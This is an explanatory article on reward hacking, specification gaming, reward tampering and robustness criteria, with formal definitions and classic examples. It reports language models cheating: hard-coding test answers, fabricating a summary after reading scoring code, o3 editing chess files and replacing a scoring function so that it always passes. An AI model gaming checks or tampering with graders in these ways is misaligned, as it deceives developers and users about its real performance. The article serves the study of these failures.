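# Reward hacking, coherent behaviour and adversarial robustness criteria

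## What reward hacking is and what a robustness criterion asks

Reward hacking is a failure in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system raises the score that people train or judge it on without achieving what they meant the score to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. People pick a reward that a computer can calculate, which usually differs from what they want, such as a clean office or a well-run race, and only tends to rise with it. Researchers disagree about how widely to use the term and whether it means the same as specification gaming, but they agree on this basic meaning.

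### Agents, rewards and graders

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an agent as a program that can interact with its environment, take in information and act on its own towards a goal that someone else has set. A program that plays a video game is an agent, and so is a language model that edits files and runs commands. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it chooses actions, and training changes this rule. In the simplest mathematical setting, a policy gives the probability of each available action in each state the agent can be in.

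The intended objective is what the designers or users want. The true reward, R, expresses that objective as a function that assigns a number to each action in each state. Usually nobody can write that function down, so designers use a proxy reward, R̃, a measurable score that stands in for it. The grader is whatever computes the proxy, such as a few lines of code, a scoreboard, a suite of software tests, or a second neural network trained to predict how people would rate an answer.

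These symbols come from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. To compare policies over a whole run, they use J(π), the expected total reward of policy π:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all random outcomes. We can compute J(π) with either R or R̃. Reward hacking is possible because the two can rank policies differently.

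The same paper gives the example of a household robot that can clean any of three rooms: the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Its owner values the rooms equally, so R gives one point for each. But the owner mentions only the attic, so R̃ gives one point for the attic and nothing for the others. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both functions, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 under R̃ and 2 under R. A robot that chooses between these policies by R̃ therefore picks the worse one. A proxy that counts every room can still misrank policies if its scores are too coarse. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, and the proxy gives one point for each, then it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the true totals are 2.5 and 3. Skalse and colleagues base their formal definition of a hackable proxy on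 reversals like these.

Designers could avoid all this by training on R, if they had it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that language model developers do not have it because true human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because properties such as truthfulness and safety are difficult to define with a simple algorithm. Developers therefore compress what people want into a much simpler evaluator and train the model against that.

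### CoastRunners

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was training agents on video games, including CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

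Training then produced a policy they had not expected. The agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It did not finish the race, but it scored higher than a player can by completing the course in the normal way, and on average about 20 percent higher than human players.

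In the terms above, R̃ was the game score, the grader was the game's own scoring code, and R was something like finishing fast and ahead of the others, which nobody had written down as a function. The agent was superhuman at R̃ but worse at racing than a beginner who reaches the finish line. OpenAI remarks that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. If the players behind the human average did, the 20 percent figure compares an agent that went only for points with people who were mostly trying to do something else.

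Retellings differ slightly from OpenAI's own account. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn. OpenAI describes them as the game's score. Its researchers reused a measure that the game's makers had designed for human players, and which had presumably worked well enough because those players wanted to race anyway.

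Today's language models do something similar when they write code that passes its tests without doing its job. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists this example beside the boat race, describing models that write trivial or hard-coded solutions to pass unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program's behaviour. For example, if the tests try a sorting function on two particular lists, a model could write code that stores the two sorted lists and returns whichever one the test expects. This code would pass the tests but could not sort any other list.

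*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) turns this into a measurable definition. The proxy reward, R̃, is a solution's score on the tests that the model trains against. The true reward, R, is its score on a separate "gold" test suite that is not used in training. Both range from 0 to 1, and a solution counts as a hack when R̃ reaches one threshold while R stays at or below another. Because the gold suite is also a set of tests, R is still a stand-in for what users want, though a better one than R̃.

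### Where exploits come from

Earlier in 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had given a general account of the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were concerned with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They placed reward hacking among the accidents that start with a wrong objective, where the designer sets an objective with some easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. If it earns reward for seeing no messes, it can shut off its vision or cover a mess with something opaque. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. A learning algorithm is guided only by the reward, and nothing in the reward marks these solutions as illegitimate.

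Amodei and colleagues list six causes of reward hacking. One is that agents rarely observe their goals directly. The robot sees the office only through a camera, so its designers end up rewarding what the camera shows. A second is complexity. The larger the system and the more strategies open to the agent, the more likely it is that the agent can exploit some flaw, much as long programs contain more bugs than short ones. A third is that rewards may refer to abstract concepts. Recognising these may require a neural network, which carefully chosen inputs can fool. A fourth is feedback loops. An advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular still, until the number of clicks no longer indicates which advertisements are useful.

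The fifth cause is that a physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could interfere with that device. For example, a program that plays a board game and can reach the sensor that counts the score might alter it. This is called reward tampering, or "wireheading", and Amodei and colleagues thought this form of reward hacking was particularly hard to avoid.

The sixth is Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original wording, which says that an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that offices get cleaner in proportion to the bleach the cleaning robot uses,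 and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain.

CoastRunners fits this sixth cause best. Points and progress go together for anyone who drives around the course, but they stopped going together when an agent optimised hard for points alone. This divergence can also come late and suddenly. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which R and R̃ rise together early in training, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps climbing. A designer who watched only R̃ would see steady improvement throughout.

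Amodei and colleagues thought it more fruitful to look for general causes that make the right objective hard to choose than to treat each such case as a particular designer's mistake, to be fixed by choosing a better objective. They wrote that reward hacks can lead to "coherent but unanticipated behavior". They also wrote that a machine learning system has, in some sense, "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", a phrase that belongs to the study of robustness.

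### Average case, worst case and adversaries

Average-case performance is a system's expected result over the situations it ordinarily meets. If v(x) is the result in situation x, this is E[v(x)], with x drawn from some distribution. Worst-case performance is the result in the least favourable situation within some set, which is the minimum of v(x) over that set. Computer science has traditionally worked with worst cases. As *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) explains, theorists call a problem hard if some of its instances are hard, even if the typical instance is easy. Classical supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, focuses on average-case performance. The two measures can differ greatly because rare failures barely affect an average.

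In machine learning, an adversary is anything that chooses inputs or situations to make a system fail. For example, in *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. In one picture, a clock sits next to a note reading "taxi", and the model has to choose between "clock" and "taxi". It chooses "taxi" when the word is visible, but "clock" when the researchers blank out the note.

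Across 99 models that match images with text, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. One such model from OpenAI fell from 99.2 percent to 33.9 percent, while GPT-4o, a later and much larger OpenAI model, fell only from 99.5 percent to 96.8 percent. The two were nearly tied on the clean pictures, so a buyer who looked only at average accuracy on ordinary inputs would have missed the difference. These figures are still generous estimates of worst-case accuracy, because each photograph has only one note, and an attacker who could try many words would do at least as well.

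Robustness is the ability to hold up under this kind of pressure. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) equate it with good worst-case performance and show that skill does not guarantee it. The programs they study play the board game Go far above human level on average, yet lose to adversaries that the researchers trained specifically to beat them. A system meets one of their criteria, human-robustness, if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person could take over and reliably and deliberately get a substantially better outcome.

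An adversary does not need intentions. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the adversary may be a fairly stupid optimisation process, such as the routine that adjusts a network's weights during training. That routine increases R̃ by any available route, so if the grader gives high marks to some worthless behaviour, training may well arrive at it even if nobody is looking for it.

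A robustness criterion therefore has to specify more than "the worst case". It needs a range of situations, since every system fails somewhere if the range is wide enough. It also needs a standard, such as what a competent person would achieve, and a measure of performance. Reward hacking complicates the choice of measure. In CoastRunners, the boat did better than people when measured by R̃ but badly when measured by R. This happened in ordinary play, without an attack or a search for a rare worst case. Whether it counts as a lack of robustness depends on which reward the criterion uses and on whether the agent or the grader is being tested.

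### Coherence, and where the fault lies

Coherence is the degree to which behaviour consistently serves one objective, intended or not, across situations and repeated runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's errors into bias (a tendency towards the same wrong outcome) and variance (differences between runs of the same task). They call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. A boat that circled the lagoon in every run would have an error-incoherence near 0 if the goal were to finish the race.

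An agent may exploit its reward and still score above human level. Whether it then fails a test of robustness depends on which of three places we put the fault in.

Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm", and from the standpoint of algorithm design they count the discovery of a loophole as a good sign. If they are right, the boat succeeded by the only test it was given, its reward, and the designers should have set a different one.

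The FAR.AI essay supports treating reward hacking as a robustness failure in the grader. When a learned grader supplies the training signal, training teaches the agent, in part, to exploit the grader. The grader therefore faces an adversary from the start of training and has to give sound scores even in the worst case.

A third view is that the agent itself is not robust. Tseng and colleagues write about Go, not reward hacking, but their standard also applies here. A system can score far above human level and still do things that a person of ordinary skill would know to avoid. A person steering in that lagoon who knew the game was a race would have returned to the course.

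## How reward hacking differs from specification gaming

The phrase "reward hacking" implies that a reward caused the behaviour. This is true of the CoastRunners boat, which learned to circle because it was trained on the game's points. It may be false of a language model that cheats on a task in its prompt, since the model may never have been rewarded for cheating. Researchers use the terms in four main ways. Some treat reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms, and others make specification gaming the wider class. A scheme from 2018 divides reward hacking according to whether the agent exploits the reward or interferes with its calculation. A proposal from 2026 separates flaws in a training reward from cheating on a task in a prompt.

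### One name or two

The 2026 essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* quotes an explanation from LessWrong, a discussion forum for AI safety and related subjects, that gives "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking. The explanation defines both terms as what happens when an AI trained with reinforcement learning achieves the literal specification of its objective but not the outcome its programmers intended. The essay also uses the terms interchangeably, but then distinguishes between the different behaviours they cover.

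Using the two terms interchangeably caused little confusion for the game-playing agents of the 2010s. The reward was the researchers' only statement of their goal to the agent, so satisfying the letter of the specification was the same as collecting the reward. Language models also receive a statement of the goal in the prompt. A model can violate the spirit of its prompt in a way that no training reward encouraged, and it can also earn training reward through habits unrelated to any particular prompt.

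The 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI* had already defined the class more broadly, as any solution that "literally satisfies the stated objective" but fails to solve the designer's problem. Its examples include reinforcement learning agents that hack a reward function and evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, score each with a "fitness function" and make new candidates from the best ones. These algorithms can game the fitness function even though no agent is collecting reward. The post describes the category as somewhat vague and limits it to behaviour that is clearly a hack, not just a poor solution.

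Krakovna and colleagues also use the wide sense. They compare specification gaming to a student copying homework to get the right answers without learning the material. They count both the reward and the training environment as part of the specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designers had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics.

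This broad reading of "specification" matters because agents can exploit flaws in the environment even when the reward is sound. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour and separates agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. In one account that involves both, researchers rewarded agents in the strategy game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again. After the researchers patched that exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

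Specification gaming can occur without reinforcement learning. CycleGAN, an image-translation network, had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then back into photographs that matched the originals. A map cannot show all the detail in a photograph, so the network encoded the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people cannot see, then used the pattern to rebuild the photograph. This is specification gaming by any reading, but calling it reward hacking would stretch "reward" to cover every training objective.

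Recent work on language models tends to use the broader term, specification gaming, for models that have finished training. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, apply it to models that search the internet for published solutions to a cybersecurity test. They trained none of these models and studied only their behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that "reward hacking" sometimes means only exploiting a reward during reinforcement learning, and sometimes means exploiting any evaluation function, even after training. They count a model's action as "deployment-time specification gaming" if its developers or users did not intend the action and it scores highly under an evaluation function, regardless of the reward used to train the model.

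### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training agents against a reward model, which learns what a user approves of from their feedback on the agent's behaviour. The paper defines reward hacking as getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward, and it divides these loopholes into two kinds.

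In *reward gaming*, the grader runs as built but gives high reward to something undesirable. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on Atari games, in which researchers trained a reward model, froze it, and then trained a new agent against it from scratch. Over time, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted.

The other kind, *reward tampering*, is the interference with the grader that Amodei and colleagues warned of in 2016. The agent might alter the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the reward model uses, the code that implements it, or the memory that stores the reward. For instance, Super Mario World has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. In 2018 Leike and colleagues considered such examples somewhat contrived and were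 unsure whether tampering would become a problem in practice.

Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, who co-wrote that paper, also worked on the 2020 post by Krakovna and colleagues, which classifies reward tampering as a form of specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues argue that designers usually assume an agent cannot affect its own specification. This is true in a sealed simulator but not in the world, where the specification is a file on a computer or a preference in somebody's head. An agent that alters either one exploits a false assumption, just as the sliding robot did. The two works therefore classify the same behaviour differently, and a reader cannot tell from the term "specification gaming" alone whether it includes tampering.

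The border between gaming and tampering is also unclear, according to Krakovna and colleagues. They imagine a system that directs traffic and earns reward when its users are satisfied. It can give them useful directions, or it can nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach, which raises the reward by changing the preferences that define it.

### Training rewards and prompted tasks

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* objects that the term is used for two different phenomena. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* occurs when reinforcement learning reinforces a strategy that scores highly under the training reward but that the developers would not have wanted reinforced. *Task gaming* occurs when a model takes shortcuts or cheats on a task given to it in a prompt. In both cases, the model does well on a proxy but fails the intention behind it. In misspecified-reward exploitation,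 the intention is the developers', and training has optimised the model directly against the proxy. In task gaming, the intention is the user's, and the proxy is a check the model knows about, such as a set of test cases, which may have played no part in its training.

The essay describes misspecified-reward exploitation as a property of (M, R, R′), where M is the model, R is the reward function that trained it and R′ is the true reward. In the symbols used for CoastRunners, these are the policy π, the proxy R̃ and the true reward R. A video of the boat circling in a lagoon is not enough to diagnose exploitation, because the diagnosis also depends on both rewards. If R̃ was the game's points and R was finishing the race, the policy exploits its reward. If the developers had rewarded progress along the course, the same circling would score badly, and we would conclude that the agent had failed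 to learn. If they had rewarded points and wanted as many as possible, R̃ and R would agree, and the circling would be a success.

Task gaming does show up in a model's behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a set of tasks, each described in its own file, and left one file empty. They told the models in the prompt that a loose check would look for a correctly formatted answer to every task. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the file for an article it had to summarise was empty. It read the scoring code, which tested only the format, and then made up a summary. We can identify this as task gaming from the record of the run, without knowing how Anthropic trained the model.

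We still need to know what the user wanted, which is sometimes unclear. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task in which a model often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere it could reach, and wrote code to read them. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit. But it admitted that trying to read answers that do not exist may not be cheating.

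Reward hacking and specification gaming often coincide, for example when training rewards a model for gaming its tests, but they can also occur separately. If a grader rates the word "genuinely" more highly than the developers intended, a model may learn to overuse it, which exploits the reward without cheating on any task. Specification gaming can also occur without reward hacking. The essay cites experiments in which models began to game tasks after training on documents about reward hacking, with no faulty reward to exploit. It also speculates that a sound reward could teach a model persistence, which could turn into cheating when a task is too hard.

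METR's wording shows how easily the two terms are confused. It follows the common habit of calling any cheating on tasks "reward hacking", but cautions in a footnote that the model receives no reward for its scores on METR's evaluations. METR instead takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating did bring reward, and carried the habit into evaluations that presumably resemble its training. In a comment below the essay, its author welcomed the footnote but replied that METR's results do not fully support this explanation, since other kinds of training could produce the same behaviour.

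The distinction would nearly disappear for a model that worked out how training would score it and cared about that score for its own sake. Such a model would treat training as a task to cheat on. According to the essay, no such model was known at the time of writing, though experiments on reward-seeking have begun to look for the tendency.

### Four cases

Four cases show where the usages agree. The oldest is a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Picking up and placing the block is difficult, so the arm flipped it over instead, which left the bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues use this as their main example.

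The next case is an agent that rewrites its own score, as the Super Mario flaw would allow. The one after that is a chatbot that flatters its users because the people who rated its answers during training liked flattery. This habit, known as sycophancy, is common enough that surveys discuss it on its own. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* groups it with wordiness and excessive politeness, as exploits of surface features that tend to go with high reward, and lists manipulation of the grader separately.

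The last is an experiment that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. The researchers told language models to win a game against a strong chess engine on a computer where the models could also run commands. Some models altered the game's files instead of outplaying the engine. Kouremetis and colleagues report that o3, an OpenAI model from that year, did this in 88 percent of runs. Older chat models such as GPT-4o did not do this unless explicitly nudged.

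| Case | As synonyms | Specification gaming as the wider class | Leike and colleagues | The 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego block flipped over | Either name | Reward hacking, within specification gaming | Reward gaming | Misspecified-reward exploitation |
| Agent rewrites its own training score | Either name | Reward hacking, within specification gaming | Reward tampering | No clear place |
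| Chatbot flatters because raters liked it | Either name | Reward hacking, within specification gaming | Reward gaming | Misspecified-reward exploitation |
| o3 alters the chess files | Either name, if a prompt counts as the objective | Specification gaming only | Neither, as no reward was involved | Task gaming |

The essay classifies the Lego, flattery and chess cases this way, and the other entries follow from the definitions. Only the Lego case is straightforward throughout. Flattery is harder to classify because Leike and colleagues count raters' feedback among the things an agent can tamper with. A chatbot that merely produces what raters already like is gaming the reward, but one that charms them into marking less strictly comes close to tampering. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call sycophancy a form of deployment-time specification gaming because they are interested in what a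 finished model does to its users.

The 2026 proposal has a gap when an agent rewrites its own score. Misspecified-reward exploitation requires a high score according to the reward function, but an agent that overwrites the number in memory may score badly according to the function as written. That function could even state perfectly what the developers want, because the fault is in the machine's security. In an evaluation, the proposal classifies the same behaviour as task gaming. For example, when METR asked o3 to solve programming-contest problems, o3 once replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success, then submitted a trivial program. This also resembles reward tampering, except that the number o3 changed was never a reward.

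Whether the chess case is gaming depends on how we read the prompt. Altering the position breaks the well-known rules of chess. But programmers routinely edit game files when they test chess engines, so when a model is told to win and has access to those files, it may be unclear whether the rules apply. The older chat models did not alter the position, which is weak evidence that the natural reading was to play by the rules, since they may not have come up with the trick.

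### What turns on the choice

Confusing the two terms most immediately affects which cause people infer. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* uses Palisade's chess paper as its example. The paper explains specification gaming with cases of faulty training rewards, but its own experiment shows models cheating on a prompted task and does not examine any model's training. The essay does not accuse Palisade of confusing the two, but says a reader could easily conclude that the experiment had revealed something about the reward that trained o3.

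Other evidence does connect such behaviour with reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first one further, including with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed its specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding environments and 43 percent elsewhere, which fits with much of this training having used coding problems.

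This makes training a likely cause, but does not show that it rewarded exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the models may have gamed similar tasks during training or picked up the tendency from harmless reasoning. Ability also plays some part, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat. Using a name that presupposes a faulty reward would mean assuming the cause before investigating it.

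Whether a failure is gaming or tampering also affects the remedy. The Lego arm's designers need a better reward. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. Leike and colleagues think that improving the reward model can in principle solve reward gaming, but say that whether it will in practice is one of the biggest open questions for their approach. A more accurate reward model may not help against tampering, and developers may need to secure the software, hardware and feedback instead.

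Developers have more ways to address task gaming because a language model, unlike the Lego arm, can read instructions. Kouremetis and colleagues found that a stern warning in the prompt cut the share of tasks on which models tried to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues reduced gaming, without eliminating it, by letting models give up on tasks they could not complete. The 2026 essay recommends training models to be less intent on appearing successful and more willing to admit defeat. Developers should also repair any faulty reward that caused the cheating, but better training environments alone will not be enough when the cheating has another cause.

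Finally, the choice of term limits what an evaluator may conclude. In a 2025 account of cheating on AI evaluations, NIST, the US standards institute, uses "reward hacking" for training and "cheating" for evaluations. NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, because the test then doesn't measure what the evaluator thinks it does. This holds whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. By this standard, o3's wins are no evidence of skill at chess, even if the puzzle about the chess prompt remains unsolved. To conclude that o3's training reward was faulty, an evaluator would need to know what that reward was, which outsiders seldom do.

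Even a claim about behaviour alone needs context. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, recommends that evaluators report whether the model could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs they made, what rule they used to identify exploits, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. METR found reward hacking by o3 more than 43 times as common in one set of tasks as in another, and thought this might be because the model could see the entire scoring function in the first set. A rate of cheating, such as the 88 percent in the chess experiment, therefore describes a model together with its test environment.

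### The terms from here on

From here on, *specification gaming* is the broadest term. It covers any case in which a system meets the literal terms of a stated objective without achieving the intended outcome, with or without a reward signal. *Reward hacking* means obtaining proxy reward through exploits. The proxy is a score used to train the agent, unless the text makes clear that it was used only for evaluation. *Reward tampering* is reward hacking in which the agent changes or bypasses the grader. *Task gaming* means cheating on a task given in the model's prompt, regardless of which training led the model to do so. Some researchers, such as METR, call this "reward hacking", but their evidence concerns the model's behaviour and does not establish what reward produced it.

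## The view that the reward is at fault, not the agent

The simplest defence of the CoastRunners agent is that it beat human players at collecting points, the only thing its training rewarded. On this view, the people who chose the task made the mistake, and the agent had no robustness problem if robustness means continuing to do a task well when conditions get harder.

To support this view, Krakovna and colleagues place the robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's Move 37. The Go program played this pivotal move in its match against the champion Lee Sedol, and it surprised human experts. In both cases an algorithm found an unexpected way to score well. We admire Move 37 because AlphaGo's designers wanted to win at Go. Since the two cases differ only in relation to what the designers wanted, the difference is hard to describe as a defect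 in the agent.

There is also evidence that more capable agents hack rewards more, which would be surprising if the cause were some weakness in the agent. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could control its actions and how much noise there was in its observations. More capable agents typically earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once ability passed a threshold. Krakovna and colleagues explain that this can happen because a poor algorithm may never find the loophole, and so may end up closer to what the designers intended.

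### Specification problems and robustness problems

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned this division of blame into a set of tests. A gridworld is a board of cells, here at most ten by ten, on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. Each environment has a reward function (the proxy reward R̃), which the agent learns from, and a performance function (the true reward R), which measures what the designers want and which the agent never observes. They call an environment a robustness problem when the two functions are identical and a specification problem when they differ.

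"AI Safety Gridworlds" classifies its version of the boat race as a specification problem. The agent moves around a small track and gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It loses 1 point per step, and a run lasts 100 steps. The performance function counts clockwise movement minus anticlockwise movement. An agent that keeps stepping backward off an arrow tile and then forward onto it enters the tile on every second step, so it earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points. An agent that drives around the track earns the same reward. But the first agent's steps cancel out, so its performance is near zero.

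The lava world is a robustness problem. The agent has to cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal worth 50 points. The researchers train it on one map and test it on another, where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Falling into the lava is bad according to both functions, so an agent that fails here has failed by the standard of its own reward.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. In the boat race, both earned a high reward by moving back and forth on the spot. In the lava test, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5, as the agents ran straight at the lava or bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. A better agent would have earned far more reward in the lava test, but no behaviour would have earned more in the boat race than moving back and forth. Leike and colleagues write that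 the poor performance scores on the specification problems are "not the fault of the agents or the hyperparameters" (the settings of the training process).

They also point out that training pushes an agent to overcome robustness problems, because a more robust agent will usually collect more reward, but nothing pushes it to correct a faulty reward function. They conclude that specification problems probably deserve higher priority in safety research.

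### When raising the proxy lowers the true return

The gridworlds show that a proxy can go wrong, but not how common such proxies are. Skalse and colleagues answered this with a definition. Write J̃(π) for the expected proxy return of policy π, and J(π) for its expected true return. The pair of rewards is *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

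J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the expected proxy return but lowers the expected true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, meaning that raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to two policies of different true value.

The household robot's owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, or [1, 1, 1]. The proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic, [1, 0, 0], is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

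Suppose that the owner mentions the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This proxy is safe as long as the robot has to pick a fixed set of rooms. Any improvement in the proxy return is worth at least one point, and the robot can lose at most one point by neglecting the kitchen, so the true return may stay the same but can't fall. Skalse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that leaving out details is fine if all of them together matter less than any single detail that the proxy includes. This example shows that leaving them out is still safe if they matter equally.

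The guarantee fails when policies can be random. Suppose the robot currently cleans the attic and kitchen, which gives a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. If it switches to a policy that cleans the attic and bedroom 55 percent of the time and otherwise does nothing, both returns become 0.55 × 2 = 1.1, which raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

| Proxy | Change of policy | Proxy return | True return |
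|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | Bedroom and kitchen → attic alone | 0 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| [1, 1, 0] | Attic and kitchen → attic and bedroom | 1 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| [1, 1, 0] | Attic and kitchen → 55% chance of attic and bedroom, else nothing | 1 → 1.1 | 2 → 1.1 |

Any probability strictly between 50 and 100 percent would do the same. A robot that fully maximised this proxy would clean the attic and bedroom every time, but the gamble still matters because training rarely jumps straight to the best policy. It moves through a series of policies that tend to score better and better. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about which policies it passes through, and ask only whether some step that looks like progress could do harm.

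### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The robot's trouble with chance is an instance of a general theorem. To state it, we need a policy's *visit counts*. For each state s and action a, the visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less because of the discount factor γ. The expected return is then a weighted sum:

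J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

The sum runs over all states and actions, so the return is linear in the visit counts. A given change in the counts always changes the return by the same amount, whatever the counts were before.

For the household robot, which acts only once, this reduces to the probabilities p, q and k of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives J̃ = p + q, while the true return is J = p + q + k. A policy that cleans each room half the time has J̃ = 1 and J = 1.5. Raising p to 0.6 and lowering k to 0.3 increases the proxy return to 1.1 but reduces the true return to 1.4. This requires only enough room to shift the probabilities slightly in the direction we want.

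The proof works the same way in any number of dimensions. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Because returns are linear, the policies that tie with a given policy under R lie on a flat surface through its point, and those that tie with it under R̃ lie on another. If the two surfaces differ, they cross, and between them is a wedge where R̃ gives a higher return than it gives the original policy and R gives a lower one. Any policy in that wedge makes the pair hackable. If the surfaces coincide, the two rewards rank all policies either identically or in opposite orders, and opposite orders are hackable.

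The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. The set of policies must contain an *open set*, which means roughly that it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. Both rewards must be non-trivial on the set, meaning that neither gives every policy the same expected return. Under these conditions, any unhackable pair of rewards must be equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies in the set identically. The theorem places no other conditions on how the environment responds to actions.

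The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. This leaves out equivalent rewards, which matter in practice. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change how policies are ranked. Potential-based shaping is a more useful case. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, such as how far along the course it is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run these extra rewards cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. An agent that goes in circles gains nothing from them, because it loses whatever it gained. Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping rewards without this property can change which policy is best, citing the CoastRunners boat as an example. Designers can therefore give an agent hints along the way without creating an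 exploit, which strengthens the case that the boat's behaviour came from a poor choice of reward.

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within some small amount of the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets.

For finite sets of policies, however, such as the robot's fixed sets of rooms, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has some non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable. The proof gradually turns the reward into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse, so stopping at the first tie gives an unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. On a line, a linear function can only rise, fall or stay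 flat, so two non-trivial rewards that don't rank the policies identically must rank them in opposite orders.

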